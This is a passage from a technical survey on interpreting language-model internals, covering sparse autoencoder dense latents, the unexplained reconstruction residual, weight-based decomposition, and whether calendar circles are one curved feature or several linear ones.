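The sparsity penalty does not explain every latent for a combination. "Famous German scientist" describes both Max Planck and Albert Einstein, so a model that knows different facts about them needs something more specific than "famous", "German" and "scientist". Selecting black circles and white triangles, as in the earlier example, also requires the network to represent combinations at some point. Huang and colleagues point out that the distinction between features and composed objects also depends on the level of description, and that an object that one layer assembles can be a feature for the next.

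The way to tell is to test combinations that were absent from training. One could train a network on 900 of the 1,000 objects and test it on the remaining 100. If it relies on components, it should handle most of the new objects about as well as the old ones. If it relies on a list, it has nothing to go on. In the simplest case, where later layers add up the contributions of the parts, its scores should also satisfy

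red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square.

If a familiar combination departs greatly from this rule but new combinations do not, that would be good evidence that the network has learned something specific about the familiar one.

This test is hard to run on a large language model because nobody knows every combination in its training text. Arbitrary pairings allow an approximate version. Twenty names can be paired one-to-one with twenty foods in more than 10¹⁸ ways, so a model that answers questions about a random arrangement cannot store a feature for every arrangement.

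Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a vision-language model described scenes less accurately as more of the objects shared features. This pattern also suggests composition, because we would expect it from a network that stored components and bound them weakly, but would have no particular reason to expect it from one with a separate feature for every object.

Models therefore compose representations in some settings, but they may also have separate features for common combinations. A network could plausibly have a direction for "Einstein" and still build "Ann loves pie" from parts. Held-out tests are needed to determine which happens in each case.

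### Decomposing weights instead of activations

A dictionary trained on activations can list combinations because nothing ties its latents to the network's own mechanisms. One response is to look for those mechanisms in the weights, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes as a natural place to look if training writes them there. The first such method, from Apollo Research, mostly separated the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Its tests also used artificial networks with known mechanisms.

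*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on each input. Removing any combination of the other pieces, partly or completely, should leave the output the same, even if an adversary chooses the combination to cause the most damage.

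The last requirement discourages decompositions that list each case separately. Suppose the network has one mechanism for colour, and a decomposition splits it into "colour of circles", "colour of squares" and so on. On a circle, only the first piece would count as necessary, so the output should be the same whether or not the others are present. But all the pieces act on the same colour directions, so leaving the others in would make the colour signal too strong and change the output.

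The results fit this reasoning. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

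A stable count does not prove that the pieces are the right ones, and the decomposition is still imperfect. With only the important pieces kept, the model predicted text about as well as it had after roughly 11% of its training. The output changed moderately when an adversary had 20 steps to choose which unimportant pieces to remove, and drastically when it had 320.

The method can find dense mechanisms. In the second of the model's four layers, it found two pieces that together direct attention to recent tokens, and these mattered on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But the method relies on most pieces being unnecessary on most inputs. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the most important circuits might be active too often for the method to work. The reply was that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of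 them were active on every token.

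## Whether dense latents are real signals or artefacts of the method

Sparse autoencoders are meant to describe each activation with a few rarely active latents, yet they regularly produce latents active on 10 to 50% of tokens. These dense latents may reflect information that the model carries on most tokens, such as position. They may also be a by-product of the autoencoder's training, in which case they reveal little about the model. Some researchers add a penalty to the training loss to remove dense latents. If these latents carry real information, the penalty may only move that information somewhere harder to find.

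### Reasons to suspect the training method

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token, on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. On GPT-2 small, whose layer has 768 dimensions, many dense latents began to appear with 256 active latents. Far more appeared with 512, and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret. An autoencoder with that many active latents can reconstruct well by learning the directions of greatest variance, much as principal component analysis does, without finding sparse features.

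Gao and colleagues also often found two latents among the ten densest that had nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity close to −1. One latent in such a pair responded most strongly to repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess moves, while its less dense opposite showed no pattern they could recognise. They conjectured that these pairs result from an optimisation failure in which the denser latent sometimes activates when it should not and the opposite latent cancels the mistake.

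Allowing too few active latents can also distort a dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from five orthogonal features. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five directions. When the average was 1.8, training moved an autoencoder that started at the correct directions away from them, and the latents for the other four features each absorbed part of the first. When the first feature tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those four latents absorbed a negative amount of it instead.

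This mixing lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active latents. The trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The latents for frequent features were the most distorted. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too few active latents, so a latent active on 30% of tokens in a language model could be a blend of several frequent features. Plascencia's experiments, in which correlated sparse features produced a dense code, raise the same worry.

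Neither study shows that dense latents in general are artefacts. With the right number of active latents, the autoencoder in the five-feature example recovered features that were active on 40% of inputs. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small in different ways and found the same densest latents each time. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of the 64-token context, and another was active on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning. A third had a large value at the first token and small, apparently meaningless values elsewhere. Random accidents of training would not keep producing the same latents, although a systematic bias in the training objective might.

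### Removing the dense subspace and training again

If dense latents come from the training procedure, they should appear whatever the activations contain. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using activations from layer 25, the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens and classed a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of them. They then deleted the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they trained a third autoencoder after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents instead.

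The autoencoder produced virtually no dense latents after the dense subspace was deleted, but it still produced many after the control deletion. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, since their number stabilised within about the first 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, but it does not show that the model has a dense feature for each of them. If a dense latent is a blend of several frequent but separate features, deleting its direction also deletes much of those features, leaving little for the blend to form from. The control is also weaker than it may seem, because it matched the number of latents, but directions that are active on many more tokens usually account for more of the variance. A stricter control would delete directions with the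 same total variance as the dense ones. The final layer is also an unusual place for the test, because the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers.

### Two latents for one line

Sun and colleagues also found that most of the densest latents come in opposing pairs. They scored every pair of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder directions. The score is close to 1 when both similarities are close to −1. (Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the team found no such duplicates.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent. The pattern held in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK autoencoders and JumpReLU autoencoders, which set values below a learned threshold to zero.

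They interpret each pair as a single line in activation space, with one latent for each sign, because latent activations cannot be negative. This fits the results better than the idea that one latent corrects the other's errors, which would require both to be active on the same token. When their encoder weights are nearly opposite, anything that raises one lowers the other, so they are rarely active together unless their biases allow a wide overlap.

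A pair of opposing latents can also be the best possible solution. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, solved the case of a single varying quantity under the usual penalty on the sum of latent values. For example, position in a 64-token context could be stored as a number from 1 to 64 along one direction. An autoencoder with one latent has to measure upwards from the lowest value, which gives an average penalty of 31.5. With two opposing latents, it can measure outwards from the middle, at 32.5, and the average penalty falls to 16. The median is the best starting point because it minimises the average distance to all the values.

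By the same reasoning, one latent should be enough when a quantity takes its lowest value (zero, for a sparse feature) on more than half of inputs, because the median is then that lowest value. Otherwise the best dictionary uses a pair of latents, one for each side of the median, so each is active on at most half of inputs. That would explain why dense latents are rarely active on more than 50% of inputs. It may also explain why one latent in a pair is so hard to interpret. If one is active on text that is more repetitive than usual, the other is active on all text that is less repetitive than usual, which has little else in common.

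Dorrell's proof does not strictly cover the autoencoders that Sun and colleagues studied, which limit the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. A pair probably still helps there, because both latents can stay off when the quantity is near its middle value, with a small loss of accuracy. In that case, the method creates the pair by splitting a line that exists in the data.

A line can also hold two separate features that point in opposite directions, like the antipodal pairs in toy models. In the toy network studied in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, two features had directions with a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the autoencoder learned only one latent for the pair, which was active for one feature and never for the other. Opposing latents in a language model might therefore represent two properties that share a dimension. This is less plausible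 for very dense latents, which are active too often to share a dimension well unless the two properties exclude each other. If they do, two features differ little from one signed quantity.

Letting a latent take either sign avoids the need for pairs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders that do this and counts how many of the top 64 latents at each site make substantial use of both signs. In the residual stream, five did so in Pythia-1B and at most one in SmolLM3-3B. The highest count was 12, for the output of an attention layer in Pythia-1B. These models therefore seem to represent some signed quantities, but only as a minority.

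### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents do in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They sorted the dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Where they are common | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10; context: throughout | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
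| Context-binding | The current topic or entity, which differs from text to text | Middle layers | Over 75% of changed completions move the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers | Over 20% of encoder weight in the ten least effective output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
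| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers | Classification score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Across layers | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some classes explain their latents better than others. Ordinary parts of speech predicted the activity of the meaningful-word latents poorly until Sun and colleagues merged them into one broad group, which raised the score to about 0.8 for many latents. The principal-component class contains one opposing pair that follows the direction of greatest variance, but identifying that direction does not explain its purpose. The alphabet latents are easier to describe. A latent for T was active on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with T. But a latent for U was active on 11% of tokens, far more often than words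 beginning with U occur, so it does not simply detect that such a word comes next.

Some dense latents appear to track position in the text. Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens onto each dense latent's direction, then correlated the projections with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the context. A small group of latents stood out clearly for each distance. When the team inserted extra line breaks into the text, one paragraph latent kept following the real paragraphs, so it was not just tracking the number of tokens since the last line break. A model needs information about its position in a sentence to predict a full stop, and this applies at every token, so it makes sense for such a feature to be dense.

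**Output entropy.** Some nullspace latents affect the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Certain directions have almost no direct effect on the scores that the language-model head gives to possible next tokens. A component along one of these directions can still make the prediction less certain, without favouring any token, because the model first applies RMSNorm, which rescales the activation to a standard length. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 3 and the part along these directions has length 4. The total length is then 5, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the useful part at 0.6 instead of 1. A gap of 5 between the scores of the two leading tokens shrinks to 3, and the odds between them fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

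In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 20% of their encoder weight in the ten most ignored directions. But three quarters of those latents were dense, and they made up 40% of all the dense latents in the layer. Sun and colleagues removed the information along such latents' directions, measured the change in the entropy of the model's output, and compared it with the change for 50 randomly chosen latents. Some changed the entropy far more than the random latents did, and one had a much larger effect than any other. The combined activity of this latent and its opposite also correlated strongly with the entropy.

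They then repeated the removal while holding the RMSNorm scaling at its original value, and the effect became much smaller. This suggests that the latent acts largely through the scaling, because freezing the scaling should have made little difference if the latent acted by raising the scores of particular tokens. However, other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so this explanation does not cover the whole class.

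**Context-binding latents** stay active over long stretches of text, and the active latent in a pair often switches when the topic changes. In one text, a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction acts as a register that tracks the active idea, much as binding IDs link an entity to its attributes.

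To test this, they gave the model a text, recorded which phrases had activated each latent in a pair, and let the model continue the text with and without steering towards one of them. A language model judge then decided which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked it unclear. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the verdicts that changed did so in the intended direction. For the 11 pairs that did best on this measure, the judge marked 2 to 5% of continuations unclear when the phrases came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

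The difference in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation usually resembles the text it continues, regardless of what the latent means. The changed verdicts are more informative, since both sets of phrases came from the same text and the judge had to choose between them. They show that these directions influence which of two ideas the model continues with, but not that a direction's meaning changes from text to text. A very general contrast, too abstract for the judge to recognise across texts, could produce the same results, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is hard to rule out.

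The classes account for less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where a set of latents spans a real dense subspace, the individual latents may not match the model's own features. Dense latents are so often active together that many different sets of directions in the same subspace reconstruct it about equally well.

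### The part that autoencoders fail to rebuild

Dense structure could also exist without any latent representing it. Dorrell shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the reconstruction residual if the feature varies widely while each latent is off, so the residual is worth searching for such structure.

Gao and colleagues found that the error fits a power law in dictionary size much better when the formula includes a constant term that larger dictionaries do not reduce. They had not expected this, since a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. They hypothesize that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise.

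They trained an autoencoder on pure noise, using normally distributed random vectors with 768 dimensions, the same width as GPT-2 small. The error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the number of latents thus removes less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. If activations contained some noise of this kind, the error from that noise would hardly shrink over the range of sizes that researchers can test, and would look like a constant.

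Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual itself. They assume that an activation h is a sum of sparse linear features plus a dense part D(h) that does not fit in any low-dimensional subspace. The residual then has three sources:

h − ĥ = features the autoencoder has not learned + D(h) + errors in the features it has learned.

To separate the sources of the residual, they used linear regression to predict it from the activation, using about 247,000 activations from each model they studied. They reasoned that a linear map can recover features missing from the dictionary, because these lie in directions largely separate from those of the features in it. A linear map may also recover the dense part. Errors in the learned features are harder to predict because the autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear.

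Across autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the regression predicted the residual vector with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. It predicted less for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. In middle layers, as the dictionary grew and the number of active latents stayed fixed, the predictable error shrank while the unpredictable error stayed roughly constant. Shi and colleagues caution that these R² values are averages over coordinates with different variances, so an R² of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the regression explains half of the residual's total variance.

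Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of the residual better than its direction, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 for the squared length. This result points towards missing sparse features. Suppose the residual is a sum of on/off features with orthogonal directions wᵢ, and feature i has size sᵢ when active. The inner product of the residual with Σ sᵢwᵢ is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which equals the squared length. A linear readout cannot predict the squared length of random noise centred on zero, because a noise vector and its negative are equally likely and equally long. The high R² is therefore hard to explain if the residual is mostly noise of this kind, although the residual's length might also be predictable because some kinds of text are harder to reconstruct than others.

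### Why the constant does not prove a dense part

The constant is an extrapolation. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted for the unexplained share of the variance, where n is the number of latents:

0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317.

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The 18.6% floor is the value the curve approaches at dictionary sizes larger than those in the study. A large collection of extremely rare features, or anything else whose error falls very slowly, could produce much the same curve without a floor.

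The constant also depends on the number of active latents. In the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, it falls from about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents to 18% with 128. A fixed dense part of the activations would not change with this number, although the share of it that an autoencoder can capture might. Errors in the learned features could also produce a constant. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a better method for choosing latents, which lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

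Engels and colleagues' estimate of the dense part depends on assumptions about how real features are arranged. They tested it on an autoencoder's reconstructions, for which the true features were known, and added random noise to imitate a dense part. The estimated dense part correlated with the added noise at 0.98, and the estimate of the autoencoder's own errors performed nearly as well. But when they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the method did not behave as expected even without added noise. They attribute this to random directions being a poor imitation of real activations. They may be right, but the estimate then relies on real features being arranged like the latents of an existing autoencoder, which is part of what is in dispute.

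The residual therefore contains real structure, some of which is probably sparse features that the method missed. The evidence is compatible with part of the residual being dense but does not measure that part reliably.

### How large the dense part might be

Sun and colleagues deleted a dense subspace that autoencoders represent with a limited number of latents. Engels and colleagues propose a different dense part, which they assume is spread over many dimensions and can't be represented by an autoencoder. The evidence for the subspace is much stronger, so it makes sense to ask how big that subspace is.

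The published figures imply roughly 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384 at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, where 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense ones. These latents span at most 105 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, or less than 5%, and fewer if many of them form pairs. Most other layers have fewer dense latents. The superposition account can accommodate a dense subspace of this size because it allows dense features their own dimensions. But the dense latents account for a much larger share of the activity than of the dictionary. Each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten are active at once.

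The true number of dense dimensions may be higher, because the sparsity penalty discourages dense latents. Researchers could correct for this by training a dictionary with the low-rank side channel that Engels and colleagues suggest, a linear map that passes a small number of dimensions through without a sparsity penalty. They could then widen the channel step by step and see when the dense latents disappear and the reconstruction error stops falling quickly. They would also have to check the channel for sparse features, because a linear map trained to reduce error will pick up any direction with high variance, even a sparse one.

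The dense subspace's overlap with sparse features matters as much as its size. If sparse features lie outside the dense subspace, dense features only reduce the number of dimensions available to them. If the two overlap, dense features interfere with the readout of sparse ones on a large share of tokens. With 105 dense dimensions out of 2,304, a random unit vector would have a component of length about 0.21 inside the dense subspace. Much smaller values for the sparse latents would suggest that the model represents the two in largely separate subspaces.

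The amount of variance in the dense subspace is weak evidence of how much the model depends on it. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variance at one site had no measurable function after the first token. A dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. A more direct test would be to delete the whole dense subspace and compare the model's loss with its loss after deleting other directions of equal variance. The test would also need to cover longer outputs and specific tasks, because a latent that tracks the current topic might have little effect on the average next token but still change what the model writes later.

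## Whether a circle of features is one curved feature or several straight ones

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. One view is that each circle is a single curved feature whose value is an angle. Another is that it consists of seven or twelve correlated linear features, one for each day or month, whose directions form a circle because of how often the words occur together.

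One circular feature and seven straight features can represent the days of the week with the same points, so only the points between the days can distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose seven features have directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a plane. When only the Monday feature is active, with value 1, the activation is exactly the point that a circular feature of radius 1 would use for Monday. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday along the circle, the radius is still 1, and the point should represent an intermediate value, such as midnight. Adding half of the Monday direction to half of the Tuesday direction gives a point with a radius of 0.90, which represents a mixture of the two days. An equal mixture of Monday and Thursday has a radius of only 0.22, while the path along the circle between them goes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

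### Finding the circles and moving around them

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and plotting the results along their main directions of variation. They expected this to work because the sparsity penalty discourages describing a circle with only two latents, which would both have to be active at once. The penalty favours covering the circle with many latents, so neighbouring ones point in similar directions.

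In GPT-2 small, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, the groups for weekdays and months did too. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The days formed seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between them.

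Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many prompts the models completed correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing among days or months | 7 | 12 |

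GPT-2 does no better than guessing, although its circles are clean, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models also failed when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

Engels and colleagues then intervened on the circles in the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at the day's token to positions on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's position in the plane defined by this map and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this intervention affected the answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation with one from a Friday prompt.

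The plane from the autoencoder's latents worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening in it raised the new answer's score to 2.0 above the original answer's, compared with 2.6 for the fitted plane. When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the latents' plane gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The latents' plane was apparently more stable than the one fitted to a single set of prompts.

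This is good evidence that later layers use the plane to determine which day the prompt mentions. But these interventions all moved the activation to one of the seven known positions, where the two descriptions agree. Engels and colleagues also tried a grid of other points, with radii from 0 to 2, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. That would also happen if later layers compared the activation with seven separate directions and selected the one with the largest inner product. The plane would then divide into seven wedges, and moving outwards within a wedge would not change the selection.

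### The model does the addition elsewhere

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "two days from Monday" by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the activation two steps around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The month and the number of months to add come together at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues could recover a circle at the month token throughout the network, but at the last token they could not do so reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the sum.

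They confirmed this by moving part of the layer-18 activation between prompts. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, moving the result of a month question into an addition prompt made the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March and would share a position on a circle of twelve.

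Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, perform most of this calculation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons also write to circles, but ones with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The model therefore calculates with circles, but not with the calendar circle that is easiest to see.

These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. Moving the activation from August to October at the month's token changes which month later layers read, and those layers can then convert October to the number 10. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only addition, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

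### Circles from word counts

Prieto and colleagues propose co-occurrence as an explanation for the calendar circle that does not depend on its use in addition. Their data record only which words appear in each Wikipedia passage, and January appears more often with December and February than with August. Principal component analysis of the twelve month columns produces a circle without any neural network. The months' directions in an autoencoder of width 1,000 formed the same circle.

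The twelve months nevertheless remained separate features. A linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. Two dimensions would almost certainly be too few for this, so the directions must extend well outside the plane of the circle. The circle appears when only the two components in which the months vary most are kept.

If the association between two months depends only on the time between them, the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year, as they were for the rippled counting curve. Karkada and colleagues work out their sizes for an association that decays exponentially over a typical distance σ, measured in half-years. The waves that go around n times have an amplitude proportional to

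1 / √(1 + π²σ²n²).

Plotting the two largest waves, the sine and cosine with n = 1, gives the circle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) prove more generally that any symmetry in how often a family of words co-occur determines the shape of their embeddings. For musical chords, the theorem gives the circle of fifths.

Word counts can therefore explain where the circle comes from, but not what the model does with it. "December" appears with "January" because both are associated with winter, as is "ski". Karkada and colleagues model such correlations as arising from a single hidden, continuous variable, the time of year, that affects many words. On their account, the two descriptions are less opposed than they first appear.

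### Presence-coding and value-coding

Prieto and colleagues distinguish features by their purpose rather than their shape. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January", and a linear classifier can detect it. Presence-coding features don't need any particular arrangement, so a circle of them needs an explanation, such as that the features co-occur and the network has too few dimensions. A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. If a network represents the sine and cosine of the same angle, plotting one against the other gives a circle even if the network has dimensions to spare.

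Two small networks were trained on tasks in which no pair of inputs appeared more than once, so that co-occurrence could not shape the representations. One network performed modular addition. The other received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and gave their relative position, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The easiest way to do this is to subtract their coordinates. A linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an average R² of 0.98.

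Prieto and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on these values by either keeping or removing only the directions for the sines and cosines or for the coordinates.

| Directions kept | City accuracy (%) | Modular addition accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9 | 100 |
| Value-coding only | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| All except value-coding | 22.4 | 3.1 |

Replacing everything except the value-coding directions with averages lowered accuracy by only about 5 or 6 points, even though this affected more than 90% of the embedding's dimensions. Removing the value-coding directions instead reduced the city network's accuracy to about that of guessing among four possible answers. These networks clearly rely on the values in their computation.

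The distinction between presence-coding and value-coding features suggests testing whether the geometry reflects co-occurrence or the needs of the task. By this test, the months in the word data count as presence-coding features, because their circle matches how often they appear together and the autoencoder's task doesn't involve calendar arithmetic. The city map and the modular circle count as value-coding features, because the inputs have no correlations that could produce the geometry.

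The test is harder to apply to a language model because co-occurrence in text and calendar arithmetic usually predict the same shape. December and January, for example, often appear together in text and are also adjacent in the calendar. Where the two explanations predict different things, the evidence is mixed. GPT-2 has circles without the arithmetic, which fits co-occurrence. But co-occurrence among twelve months gives no reason to expect a circle with period 10 in the middle of a question about months, whereas addition in decimal numbers does. The same model could therefore have presence-coding features at the month's token and value-coding features at the token where it computes the answer.

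### Why dictionaries cannot decide

A sparse autoencoder divides a circle into pieces even when the circle has no natural divisions, so finding seven latents for the weekdays does not show that there are seven features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and it levelled off only after dozens.

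The sparsity penalty is the reason. Suppose latents with directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a unit circle, and the two nearest to each point reconstruct it exactly. The sum of those two latents' values, averaged around the circle, is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. Since reconstruction is already exact with four, the only gain from adding more is a lower penalty.

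This tiling also takes latents away from other features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. An on/off feature needs only one, so a dictionary with N latents should find the N most common features. A feature manifold can keep absorbing more. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a manifold to 1/n^β. If every feature is such a manifold and β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

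N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. Even one common manifold can leave a dictionary with far fewer features than latents. In one simulation where all the other features were on/off, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this badly. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. This is probably because the encoder compares a point's projection onto the latent's direction with a fixed threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 responds to points within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. The weekday and month circles vary in radius, which is why their full shape resembles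 a cone. Tiling may therefore be less extreme in language models than on a perfect circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined what happens in practice. They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same group is active everywhere on it. Their values change smoothly as the activation moves.
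- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough to rebuild the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold if k latents span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction is accurate enough, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1). For a circle in a plane, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Seven evenly spaced latents already exceed it, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62.

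On artificial data with known manifolds, allowing too few latents to be active led to shattering and allowing too many led to dilution, with the best capture in between. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. To measure how widely each manifold was spread across latents, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution.

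The same manifold can also look different in different dictionaries. For weekdays, individual latents responded to individual days in all five types of dictionary, but the shapes of the regions they covered in activation space differed between types. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. One could describe these latents as a curve, a list of years or a two-part code, and the dictionary does not show which description matches the model.

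It can at least help to find the latents that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents on different parts of a manifold need not have similar directions. They used patterns of activity instead. For each latent i, let sᵢ be 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

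probability of a pattern ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct relation between two latents. J is positive between latents that capture a manifold together, because they are active at the same time, and negative between latents that shatter it, because one is active in place of another. Diluted manifolds produce a mixture of both. Either sign can therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same manifold.

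In a small comparison with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation clearly separated the three groups, but similarity of direction did not. A wider search recovered known groups for colours, temperature and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

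Even a perfect grouping of latents would not show whether the circle is one curved feature or several straight ones. Monday and Tuesday latents that do not activate together could be two pieces of one circle, or two separate features that rarely apply to the same token.

### Points between the days

The most direct test is to move an activation to a point between two days of the week and see what the model does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) draws a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. It then compares the results of moving activations along this curve and along a straight path between the same two days.

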